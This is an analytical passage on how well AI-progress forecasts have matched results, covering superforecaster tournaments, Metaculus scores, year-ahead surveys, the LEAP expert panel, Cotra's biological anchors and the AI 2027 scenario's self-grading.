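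The institute's finding therefore supports neither camp. The AI misses still matter despite the zero correlation, because they are good evidence that the superforecasters expected AI to advance too slowly. But they are weak evidence about extinction, since someone can accept that AI is advancing quickly and still think people will control it.

The tournament provides little evidence of whether its participants learned from a miss. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th-percentile forecast for the 2024 score on the MATH benchmark was 55%, because many had not taken account of Minerva. During the later stages, one participant cited Steinhardt's results as a warning not to underestimate progress. The group raised its forecasts, but still gave only a 9.3% chance to the score that AI eventually reached. Participants couldn't change their answers after 31 October 2022. The next set of questions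 resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, which the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### How accurate is Metaculus on AI?

Metaculus combines the forecasts of thousands of volunteers, who can update them at any time. Its Community Prediction is a median weighted by when people forecast. A separate Metaculus Prediction gives more weight to people with good records and makes the combined forecast more confident, because averages of many opinions tend to be underconfident. In 2023 Metaculus published its scores, where lower is better, on every AI question that had resolved.

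| | 64 yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | 88 questions about quantities or dates (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Uninformed forecast | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to forecasts of quantities. A forecast for a benchmark score implies a probability that the result will be below 10, another that it will be below 11, and so on. The CRPS averages the Brier scores of these probabilities.

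Metaculus published the figures to rebut a claim that its yes-or-no forecasts on AI were near chance. An earlier analysis of only some of the questions had reported a score of 0.237. Metaculus argued that even 0.207 can be a good score if the questions are hard. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives an event 40% should expect a score of 0.24. The company also simulated results assuming that the Community Prediction was perfectly calibrated, and nearly a quarter of the runs still produced a score worse than 0.207.

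This shows that the forecasts could have been calibrated, but not that they were informative. If about 30% of the AI questions had the answer "yes", someone who knew only that proportion and forecast 30% every time would have scored 0.21, barely worse than the Community Prediction. Metaculus's comparison with a constant 50% is therefore an easy test. Its results on questions about quantities are more convincing, because the community's score was little more than half that of an uninformed forecast.

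The Metaculus Prediction was better on yes-or-no questions and slightly worse on questions about quantities. Peter Mühlbacher, one of the analysts, said the community had been overconfident on the worst of the quantity questions, and that pushing the forecasts further from the middle to correct for timidity had made this worse.

Forecasters faced a tougher test in a tournament on AI progress, with cash prizes, that Open Philanthropy commissioned from Metaculus. Javier Prieto analysed it for Open Philanthropy in 2023, when 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers. He used a log score on which higher is better and an uninformed forecast gets zero. The average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all Metaculus questions about quantities. If the logarithms are in base 2, tournament forecasters typically gave the actual result 1.6 times as much probability as an uninformed forecast would, compared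 with about 4.5 times for the wider set of questions. About 70% of the tournament forecasts beat the uninformed one.

The AI questions may have been harder. But Metaculus had run an earlier series in late 2019 and early 2020 for a smaller group of its best forecasters and AI safety experts, who averaged 1.77 on eleven such questions. The sample is small and the questions were different, so it isn't clear that anyone got worse, but there is no sign of improvement either.

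### Too low on benchmarks, too high elsewhere

Prieto tested for bias by checking where each result fell within the forecast range. If forecasters have no bias, results should be spread evenly over the percentiles, with as many above the median as below it. Taking all the questions together, he found no evidence of bias. The picture changed when he separated them by subject:

| Subject | Forecasts compared with results |
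|---|---|
| Scores on AI benchmarks | Too low |
| Computing power | Too high |
| Numbers of research papers | Too high |
| Economic indicators, such as technology companies' market value | Slightly too high, but possibly by chance |

In the 2016 survey of AI researchers, forecasts that were too early also offset those that were too late. Prieto's breakdown partly supports both sides of the debate over how far to generalise from MATH. Lifland's side was right that forecasters hadn't underestimated everything about AI. But those who took MATH and MMLU as a warning were right that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores, which are more closely related to what AI can do than the number of papers is.

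Prieto gives reasons to be cautious about concluding that AI improves quickly in tests while its effects on the world lag behind. Some of the computing questions were about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI. The number of new papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before or very soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

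He found no common cause behind the ten largest misses, and none involved a paper published just before the deadline, as happened with Minerva. Forecasts that were too high tended to be much too high. When a result falls below the median of a well-calibrated forecast, it should fall below the 10th percentile about one time in five. In the tournament, more than half of the results below the median were also below the 10th percentile. Forecasts made about two years ahead were not clearly worse than those made less than a year ahead, and questions with more forecasters didn't get better forecasts.

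The Metaculus community's July 2022 predictions for the following June suggest that it had corrected for its earlier low forecasts on benchmarks, at least on MATH and MMLU. It was slower to apply the lesson to other questions. After Minerva, its expected date for an Olympiad gold medal moved from about ten years away to about seven, according to a reader who followed the question. AI won gold in three years. The forecasters had adjusted in the right direction, but they seem to have treated the MATH results mostly as evidence about that benchmark.

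### A moving date for general AI

Metaculus's most-quoted forecasts concern general AI, and none has resolved. One question asks when somebody will announce the first "weakly general" AI system, a less demanding standard than general AI. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the community had expected in early 2020. The question was still open after January 2026, which isn't by itself a miss for a median forecast. By late July 2026, according to Metaculus, the median had moved back 20 months, to September 2027.

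The harder question requires one system to pass a demanding Turing test, assemble a complicated model car, and do very well on both MMLU and a programming benchmark, according to an article collected by Longterm Wiki. Three saved copies of the forecast are available from Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*, Longterm Wiki, and the site's July 2026 page.

| Date of the copy | Median date for general AI | Years away |
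|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | January 2032 | 7 |
| February 2026 | April 2033 | 7 |
| July 2026 | November 2030 | 4 |

In the fourteen months between the first two copies, the community's forecast date for general AI moved about fifteen months later. This kept general AI seven years away, much as early forecasters tended to keep it fifteen to twenty-five years away. During those fourteen months, AI won Olympiad gold, which nearly all the XPT participants had thought unlikely. Over the next five months, the forecast date moved forward by almost two and a half years.

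Neither movement shows whether the community was learning. The model car requirement makes the date depend partly on robots, so forecasters could raise their expectations of AI mathematicians and still think the system is seven years away. The community also grew from about 1,400 forecasters in the first copy to about 1,800 in the second, so newcomers may account for some of the movement. The distribution was also wide. In December 2024 its middle half ran from July 2027 to April 2043, and all three medians fall well within that range.

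Metaculus keeps each forecaster's history, so its staff could in principle check whether forecasters whose MATH predictions were too low later moved their date for general AI. The published medians don't show this or the reasons for each change. The Forecasting Research Institute has since taken a more direct approach by asking its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel again about a forecast from the summer of 2025, as reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

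## Year-ahead surveys and a panel that asks the same people again

The Metaculus medians show how a community's forecasts moved, but not why. A survey that the AI Digest ran around the end of 2024 also collected some of the forecasters' reasons. In it, 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later compared their answers with the results.

The participants weren't typical of AI researchers. Nearly three-quarters had some experience in the field, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, while the researchers in Grace's 2023 survey put it at 2047. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. If people who expect a great deal from AI tend to overestimate its progress over a single year, this group should have overestimated it.

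| Question for the end of 2025 | Value when people forecast | Median forecast | Result | Share of 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is the human experts' baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (tasks from professional cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
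| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

Two benchmarks have a second starting value because OpenAI announced the results of its o3 model while the survey was open. More than a third of participants gave the optional ranges.

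Some forecasts were too high and others too low. Epoch AI first recorded a score of 66.3% for OSWorld and called the forecast fairly close, but later revised the score to 72.6%, which doubled the error. The benchmark's maintainers had also changed most of its tasks in July, so participants had predicted the score on a somewhat different test.

### Why the forecasts missed

A few dozen people explained their Cybench forecasts. Some wrote that the tasks looked hard, without working out what the existing trend implied. Many others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores for fear of scrutiny, because a model that does well in cybersecurity contests may also be good at breaking into computers. Forecasters could correct this second error, which is about what companies disclose, without changing their view of how fast AI improves.

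Participants also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk of its models helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. Under OpenAI's rule, a model was high risk if it either let an expert develop a new kind of threat or helped someone with basic training enough to create any threat at all. Many participants argued that a new kind of threat was unlikely, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But either condition was enough, so that argument alone couldn't justify a low probability, and they were wrong to doubt how much a model could help beginners.

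The largest miss was on revenue. The survey asked for annualised revenue, the yearly total that current sales would produce. Some participants may have predicted total revenue for 2025 instead, which would be lower, though only two of the 33 written explanations clearly did so and nine mentioned annualised revenue. A better explanation is that the $4.7 billion starting figure was out of date, because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic together were at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure, and the same multiple of $6.4 billion is about $22 billion, so the old figure explains at most two-fifths of the gap. The rest came from the growth rate, since many participants extrapolated growth of two to three times a year and revenue grew about 4.8 times.

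In the Metaculus tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned, forecasts of economic indicators had been slightly too high. Someone who concluded from this result that AI does better on tests than in the economy would have made the revenue forecast worse.

On public concern, a few participants expected job losses and worries about safety to make AI a leading political issue within the year. Epoch AI suspects that most people just chose a round number such as 1% or 2%, in which case they had no method to revise.

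### Should the SWE-bench forecasters have changed anything?

People who expected high scores on SWE-bench Verified argued that the newest models were well suited to coding, that companies tuned their models to this benchmark, and that scores rise quickly once they start rising. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were all broadly right and finds it puzzling that the score didn't end closer to 90%. Faulty questions probably affect only 5% to 10% of the test, so they don't explain the shortfall. The remaining explanations are real weaknesses in the models or chance. Epoch AI concludes that forecasters as a whole needn't "update much".

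The ranges support this, since 87% of them contained the result. Most people who gave a range therefore made an ordinary error rather than a miss. An error of seven percentage points also looks small beside the 20-point error on Cybench.

But percentage points can mislead near the top of a scale. After o3, a forecast of 88% on SWE-bench meant a gain of about 16 points, and the actual gain was nine. On Cybench, the median forecast implied a gain of 27 points, and the actual gain was 47. In both cases the smaller gain is a little under three-fifths of the larger, so the errors are about the same relative size, in opposite directions. The SWE-bench error is smaller for participants who started from the older score of 55%. It would be inconsistent to look for a flaw in the reasoning behind one error and attribute the other to chance.

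Epoch AI found that all the models it had run on SWE-bench had together solved 87% of the problems. A forecast of 88% therefore required one model to do slightly better than all of those models combined. Nobody had that figure when the forecasts were made, and it isn't a ceiling, because new models can solve problems that earlier ones couldn't. Still, the same calculation for the models available in January would have helped forecasters check the argument that scores were about to reach the top.

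Epoch AI adds that some individuals may need to change more than the group does. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the project's staff finished between 10th and 41st. Jonas Vollmer, who ranked highest of the three, did worst relative to other forecasters on SWE-bench, and the other two did worst on RE-Bench. All three had expected faster progress than occurred.

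### Two errors behind an accurate median

The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was almost perfect, but few participants deserve credit for it, because it combined two groups that missed in opposite directions. Participants who forecast before OpenAI announced o3's results, when the best score was 2%, had a median about 30% below the final result. Those who forecast after the announcement had a median about 10% above it.

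Epoch AI's analyst had made the second group's mistake on a larger scale. In May 2025 he expected a score clearly above 50%, and he still thinks 75% would not have been unreasonable. He now says he relied too much on o3's sudden jump. He had also assumed that AI would solve the easier problems first, but the benchmark's difficulty levels were a poor guide to which problems AI would solve, partly because a model can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument. Part of the jump was due to measurement, since OpenAI tested o3 itself and reported about 25%, while Epoch AI's own highest score for it was 18.7%. These forecasters changed their minds slightly too much after a surprise, unlike Tetlock's political experts, who changed theirs too little.

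Across all seven questions, about 77% of the 80% ranges contained the result. That is only mild overconfidence, most of it on revenue, where 58% of ranges did. But seven results is a very small sample, and people who volunteer a range may think harder about uncertainty than those who don't.

AI Futures Project notes that the forecasters were about right on benchmarks, which would "naively" suggest that HLMI is on course for their median date of 2030. But participants who expected HLMI after 2030 did slightly better on the benchmark questions than those who expected it sooner, by a margin that could easily be chance. Some people with later dates expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but doubt that the scores reveal much about real work. As in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, both camps predicted the results about equally well, so the results can't settle which camp is right about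 the long run.

The survey's second round closed on 25 January 2026. It adds questions on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up work. The round covers all of 2026, so the results will come only after the year ends. If enough people took both surveys, the organisers could check whether those who extrapolated two- to threefold revenue growth in the first chose a higher rate in the second.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

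The Forecasting Research Institute built the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to follow individuals in this way. The panel began in June 2025, is due to run for three years, and asks five or six questions roughly every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* describes 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three waves of questions: 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year and can win prizes for accuracy, judged by proper scoring rules, and for the best written explanations.

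*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that questioning the same people repeatedly may help separate real changes of mind from noise and show which experts update most appropriately.

Among the experts who responded, 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those the institute invited, and 8% worked at leading AI laboratories, compared with 18% of those invited. Giving more weight to under-represented groups barely changed the results. Dropout could be a bigger problem for a study of learning. The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, but only 4% between the second and third. If people whose forecasts are going badly are more likely to leave, those who remain will seem to learn better than experts in general.

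### What some of the questions measure

The institute misdescribed one of the panel's first headline findings. The organisers had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose "rapid", at the end of 2030, as the best match among three scenarios for AI progress. The institute reported instead that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer.

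A reader, Yarrow Bouchard, noticed the mismatch, and the blogger titotal explained why it matters in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. In an example adapted from titotal, an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The expert expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. Under a squared-error score, which the institute uses, the expert's best answer is the probability-weighted average of those two shares, which is 36% rather than the expert's own 23%. Under an absolute-error score, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the likelier case.

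At least one superforecaster on the panel, David Mathers, admitted answering the wrong question. The institute corrected its paper and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, which now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, a co-author of the paper, defended the design, arguing that asking about the panel's vote gives the organisers something to score and that an expert who will always choose "rapid" can still usefully predict what colleagues will choose. He also argued that the problem had no large effect on the paper's five main findings. titotal accepted that one flawed question doesn't invalidate the rest, but would have asked experts for their own view as well.

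Correcting the description could not fix the answers, because nobody knows how many panellists answered which question. If the institute asks the question again, a change in the answers could mean that panellists have changed their views of AI, changed their views of one another, or read the question more carefully.

Good Judgment, the company that supplied the panel's superforecasters, raised a second dispute over reporting in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). It objected that the Forecasting Research Institute's blog post on the fifth wave left out important nuance about when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own test of forecasting. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* later judged the results more consistent with a tie than with a lead for AI, using a statistical extrapolation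 that becomes less reliable over time.

Strict question wording can also delay what forecasters learn from events. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert and superforecaster gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after that survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. A panellist who expected governments not to intervene until the 2030s has not been proved wrong on this question, but should probably still expect intervention sooner.

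Many later questions depend on the scenarios. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert predicted 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow. Only the forecast for the scenario that occurs can be checked, and the organisers will first have to decide which one occurred.

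### Near-term forecasts against results

In the first wave, in the summer of 2025, panellists saw a best FrontierMath score of 19%. The median expert expected 75% by the end of 2030. By the end of 2025 the score was 40.7%, so almost two-fifths of the expected gain had come in about a tenth of the time. The forecast could still prove correct, since the remaining problems may be much harder. The lowest quarter of expert forecasts, which were 60% or less by 2030, are the closest to being exceeded.

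The panel also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. This implied an earlier date than the AI Impacts respondents' median of about 2054, though they were asked about AI working without further human input. Benjamin Todd reports that AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, about a year after the panel answered, and that in November the Lean community certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. If the panel's 60% were spread evenly over the period, the first year would get only about 4%, so the timing was a surprise even to the typical panellist. A quarter of experts had given 30% or less for the whole period.

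The clearest miss was in programming. LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) tests AI systems on difficult competition problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a survey that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025. The median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute concluded that the median expert had substantially underestimated progress, and linked this to the low forecasts in its earlier tournament.

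A reader objected that the test had only 15 problems. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had each solved just one, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two more than their combined total. The objection is a fair reason not to read too much into the result. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more of 15 problems about 5% of the time, and with several models taking the test, one of them might well get lucky. But the organisers had asked for the highest score that any model would reach, so forecasters should have allowed for luck raising that score.

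The eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included a forecast of the 80% time horizon. This is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes 80% of the time. The evaluation group METR measures it, and the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview version of Anthropic's Mythos model. In under three weeks, the record had risen more than four-fifths of the way to the experts' forecast, with more than seven months of the year left.

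### The same question nine months later

In that eighth wave, the institute also repeated a question from the first. Panellists predict how AI's impact on society by 2040 will compare with that of other technologies, using a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Panellists spread their probability across the levels, which gives each person an average level.

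*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the results, compares the answers of people who took part both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

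Because the same people answered both times, these changes can't be due to new participants, as changes in the AI Impacts surveys or on Metaculus might be. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely level also rose, from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters' most common choice moved from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" in 2026.

About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. If those percentages describe the 264, roughly 40 people made a large move up and 29 a large move down. If large moves were equally likely in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance almost a quarter of the time. Some of the movement is therefore probably noise, from people who would give a different answer on a different day.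 The institute could measure this noise by repeating a question after a week or two, when little has happened.

The experts' probabilities also changed little. In the first wave, the experts as a group gave AI a 32% chance of being at least a technology of the millennium by 2040. In the eighth they gave it 35%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.1. Paul Christiano had planned to roughly double his odds of transformative AI by 2040 in response to the Olympiad result alone. The comparison is rough, since some panellists gave their first answers after that result and the two definitions differ. It is also not known how much the panellists should have changed their forecasts, because they had not said in advance how a benchmark result would affect their view of 2040.

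Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts. One would hope for this, since superforecasters had underestimated AI more in the earlier tournament, though the panel's superforecasters may not be the same people. In the panel's first three waves, superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts. By the eighth, they gave earlier dates on two important questions. The median superforecaster expected an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. Assuming that most panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, superforecasters expected this in 2047 and experts in 2050.

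LEAP's results offer mixed evidence that panellists revised their view of 2040 but kept making short-range forecasts in the old way, a pattern similar to one in the AI Impacts surveys. The time-horizon forecast for the end of 2026 was not especially cautious. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months, a rate that a forecaster who had never heard of Mythos could reasonably have chosen. A result above the median also isn't necessarily a miss.

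The experts' forecast for eight hours is harder to understand. If they expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and the same rate of growth afterward, the horizon would have reached eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but their median date was 2030. They may have expected progress to slow sharply after 2026, or METR to run out of tasks long enough to measure it. They may also have treated eight hours as a hard milestone and chosen a date that sounded distant enough, as many respondents to the AI Impacts surveys seem to have done. The superforecasters' date of 2028 fits their own short-range forecast much better.

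The medians don't show which explanation is right, or whether the same people gave both answers. The organisers also haven't repeated a short-range question in a way that would show whether anyone's method changed. Asking the panellists who said 14% to forecast LiveCodeBench Pro again would be a good test, especially if they explained how they arrived at the new number.

After GPT-5.2's result, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that it was excited to identify the most accurate forecasters on questions like the one about LiveCodeBench Pro and see what they believe about other topics. It would be just as informative to check whether the panellists who missed by the most on that question later raised their estimates of AI's impact more than the others did. The institute could do this because it has each person's answers to both questions, and their written reasons.

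## Scenarios and models graded by their own authors

Forecasters who publish a model of AI progress show more of their reasoning than panellists do, and anyone can compare the model's assumptions with what happened.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published a model of when transformative AI would arrive. She defined transformative AI as AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra asked how much computing power it would take to train such a system, whereas Hans Moravec had asked how much it takes to run a brain.

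She started with an estimate that the brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. A 32-year-old has been alive for about a billion seconds, so a brain performs roughly 10²⁴ calculations while growing up. She based her lowest estimate, or "anchor", on this number. She based her highest on the calculations performed by every nervous system in the history of evolution, about 10⁴¹. Her middle estimates were for training a neural network about as powerful as a brain, which takes far more calculations if the network must act for months before getting feedback than if it gets feedback within seconds.

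Cotra gave each estimate a weight. She then projected the falling price of computing, the growth in spending on the largest training runs, and algorithmic progress, which reduces the computing needed for the same result. From the weighted estimates and these projections, she calculated the probability that somebody could afford to train transformative AI by any given year, which reached 50% in about 2050.

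*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) raised the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and by 2050 from 50% to 60%. Cotra's median moved ten years earlier, to about 2040, because she had loosened her definition of transformative, she thought it more likely that training with quick feedback would be enough, and AI had progressed faster than she expected. Loosening the definition changes the question, so part of the ten-year shift isn't a correction of the old forecast. The other changes put new numbers into the same structure, so this is mainly a number revision.

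Scott Alexander returned to the model in 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He credits Cotra with predicting the AI boom and thinks she was right in most of her disputes with critics, but says that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. He traces the error to algorithmic progress, the parameter she had spent the least time on. She had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200%. Over ten years, 30% annual growth makes algorithms 14 times as efficient, while 200% makes them 59,000 times as efficient. Transformative AI could still arrive in 2050, so the miss so far is in an input to Cotra's forecast rather than in its median date.

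A later model supports this diagnosis. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that Tom Davidson estimated the required computing the same way Cotra did, added the effect of AI speeding up its own development, and got 2040. With newer data on computing and algorithms, his model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

That flexibility is also a weakness, because when a model can give 2030 or 2050 depending on its user's judgement, it's easy to find a parameter afterwards that would have produced the right answer. One reader recalls putting what seemed like better values into Cotra's spreadsheet at the time and getting a median of about 2030. Cotra's 2022 update moved her date in the right direction, but another reader pointed out that none of the about five changes it listed for bringing the date forward was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress, the assumption that Alexander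 blames.

### AI 2027 and its pace

Alexander also helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the project, and Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters who had underestimated scores on the MATH benchmark, does much of its modelling. In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain fully automates its coding in early 2027. By the end of that year it has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual work.

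AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) sets out a four-step method. Forecasters write a detailed scenario, wait a while, and check whether events are roughly following it. If they are, the forecasters estimate how fast and move their later dates to match.

The speed is a multiplier. At 1x, events keep to the scenario's schedule, and at 0.5x they take twice as long. The scenario begins in April 2025, so it reaches the start of 2027 after 1.75 years. At 0.65x, that would take 2.7 years, so events scheduled for the start of 2027 would happen in about December 2027. By the same calculation, events scheduled for the end of 2027 would happen in mid-2029.

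The first grading, in February 2026, covered results up to the end of 2025.

| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | One path in the authors' model, a faster one on their graph | 1.04x the pace of the model's path, 0.66x that of the graph |
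| Uplift in AI software research | A rise during 2025 | About the level the authors had assumed for the start of the scenario |
| Computing power | Continued growth | Mostly on pace, but probably no training run much larger than GPT-4.5's |

Overall, the authors put the pace at about 0.65x. They grouped 15 predictions into categories and averaged the categories. Counting every prediction equally would have given more flattering figures, a mean of 0.75x and a median of 0.84x, but seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which they consider less informative than what AI can do.

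AI Futures Project repeated the exercise in August 2026 and put the pace at roughly 0.7x to 0.9x, depending on the measures and the type of average. Revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario, and valuations had roughly caught up with it by the spring. Uplift was still far behind. The worst error was on public salience, or how much AI is on people's minds, which showed no increase in the survey the group had chosen to measure it.

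They also graded the story, and thought the chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had held up very well. They considered the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss because, as far as they could tell, China's government had not consolidated the country's AI projects. They had also expected the leading company to be secure against major criminal groups by then, but judged that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had reached that level.

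An outsider's count gives a similar result for AI's abilities. *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality*, which follows 53 of the scenario's predictions, found in April 2026 that most of those about AI's abilities were running late, while those about security were doing better. By then Anthropic had reported that its Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws.

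### METR's productivity trials

Uplift matters more to the scenario than any other measure, because the events of 2027 depend on AI speeding up AI research. Uplift is also hard to observe. The scenario came out before METR released a randomised trial of AI coding tools, and AI Futures Project says that, without that evidence, it overestimated uplift in early 2025.

METR recruited 16 experienced developers from large open-source projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools on each one. They forecast how much time AI would save them, and METR also asked experts in economics and machine learning to predict the result.

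| | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Economics experts' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |

The 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% more time. AI may therefore have made little difference, but it is very unlikely to have saved as much time as anyone had predicted. The three groups overestimated AI in this case, whereas many misses in AI forecasting come from underestimating it.

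After doing the work, the developers lowered their estimate of the time saved only from 24% to 20%. They had not noticed the slowdown, and METR had not yet told them the result. This was not a belief-system defence, because they knew of no failed prediction to explain.

A defender of the original forecasts could say that these developers knew their code unusually well, which left little for AI to add, and that the tools of early 2025 were still poor. METR's follow-up trial, published in 2026, offers a test of the second explanation. It found an uplift of 1.04x to 1.2x, according to AI Futures Project, meaning that tasks took somewhat less time with AI. METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to join a study that would sometimes forbid it. The same problem makes it hard to say how much the tools had improved. But anyone who had concluded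 from the first trial that AI would keep slowing programmers down would probably have erred in the opposite direction from the original forecasts.

### The date in the title

In December 2025, the authors published a new model with later dates, and several newspapers reported that they had postponed their prediction of doom. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) replies that the articles compared two different statistics. The old date was a mode, the year the authors thought most likely, while the new one came from the model's median settings. A forecaster can think 2027 more likely than any other year and still give it a probability well under 50%.

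The table shows the two men's medians for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks.

| When they forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

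So if 2027 ends without AGI, neither man will have missed by the usual standard. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave AGI a 23% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, with a median of November 2028, according to a reader's comment on AI Futures Project's update.

The authors still bear some responsibility for the confusion. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. That median had slipped from 2027 to 2028 by the time they published, but they kept the title. They also concede that they didn't report their old medians very prominently. Most readers will remember the title better than a probability distribution, and forecasters who put a year in a title should expect the public to judge them by it.

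FutureSearch, a forecasting company that helped write the timelines forecast behind the scenario, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did, according to a page saved by Longterm Wiki. It argued, among other things, that AI companies might put commercial success ahead of the race to automate research. The other authors moved their dates towards FutureSearch's during 2025, then partly back in 2026. Strong revenue could fit either view, since a company that concentrates on selling its products can also afford more research.

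### Rebuilding the model

In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a detailed critique of the model behind the dates. In one version of that model, the time horizon grew superexponentially, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the next takes 4.5, the one after that about four, and the infinite series adds up to 50 months. The time horizon then becomes infinite on the same date whether it starts at one minute or one hour. titotal objected that the forecast therefore depended mostly on the choice of curve and hardly at all on current data.

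The stated defence of the curve is that AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, which amounts to an infinite time horizon that no exponential curve can reach. This is a good reason to expect some acceleration eventually, but it doesn't establish that the acceleration has begun or that 10% is the right figure.

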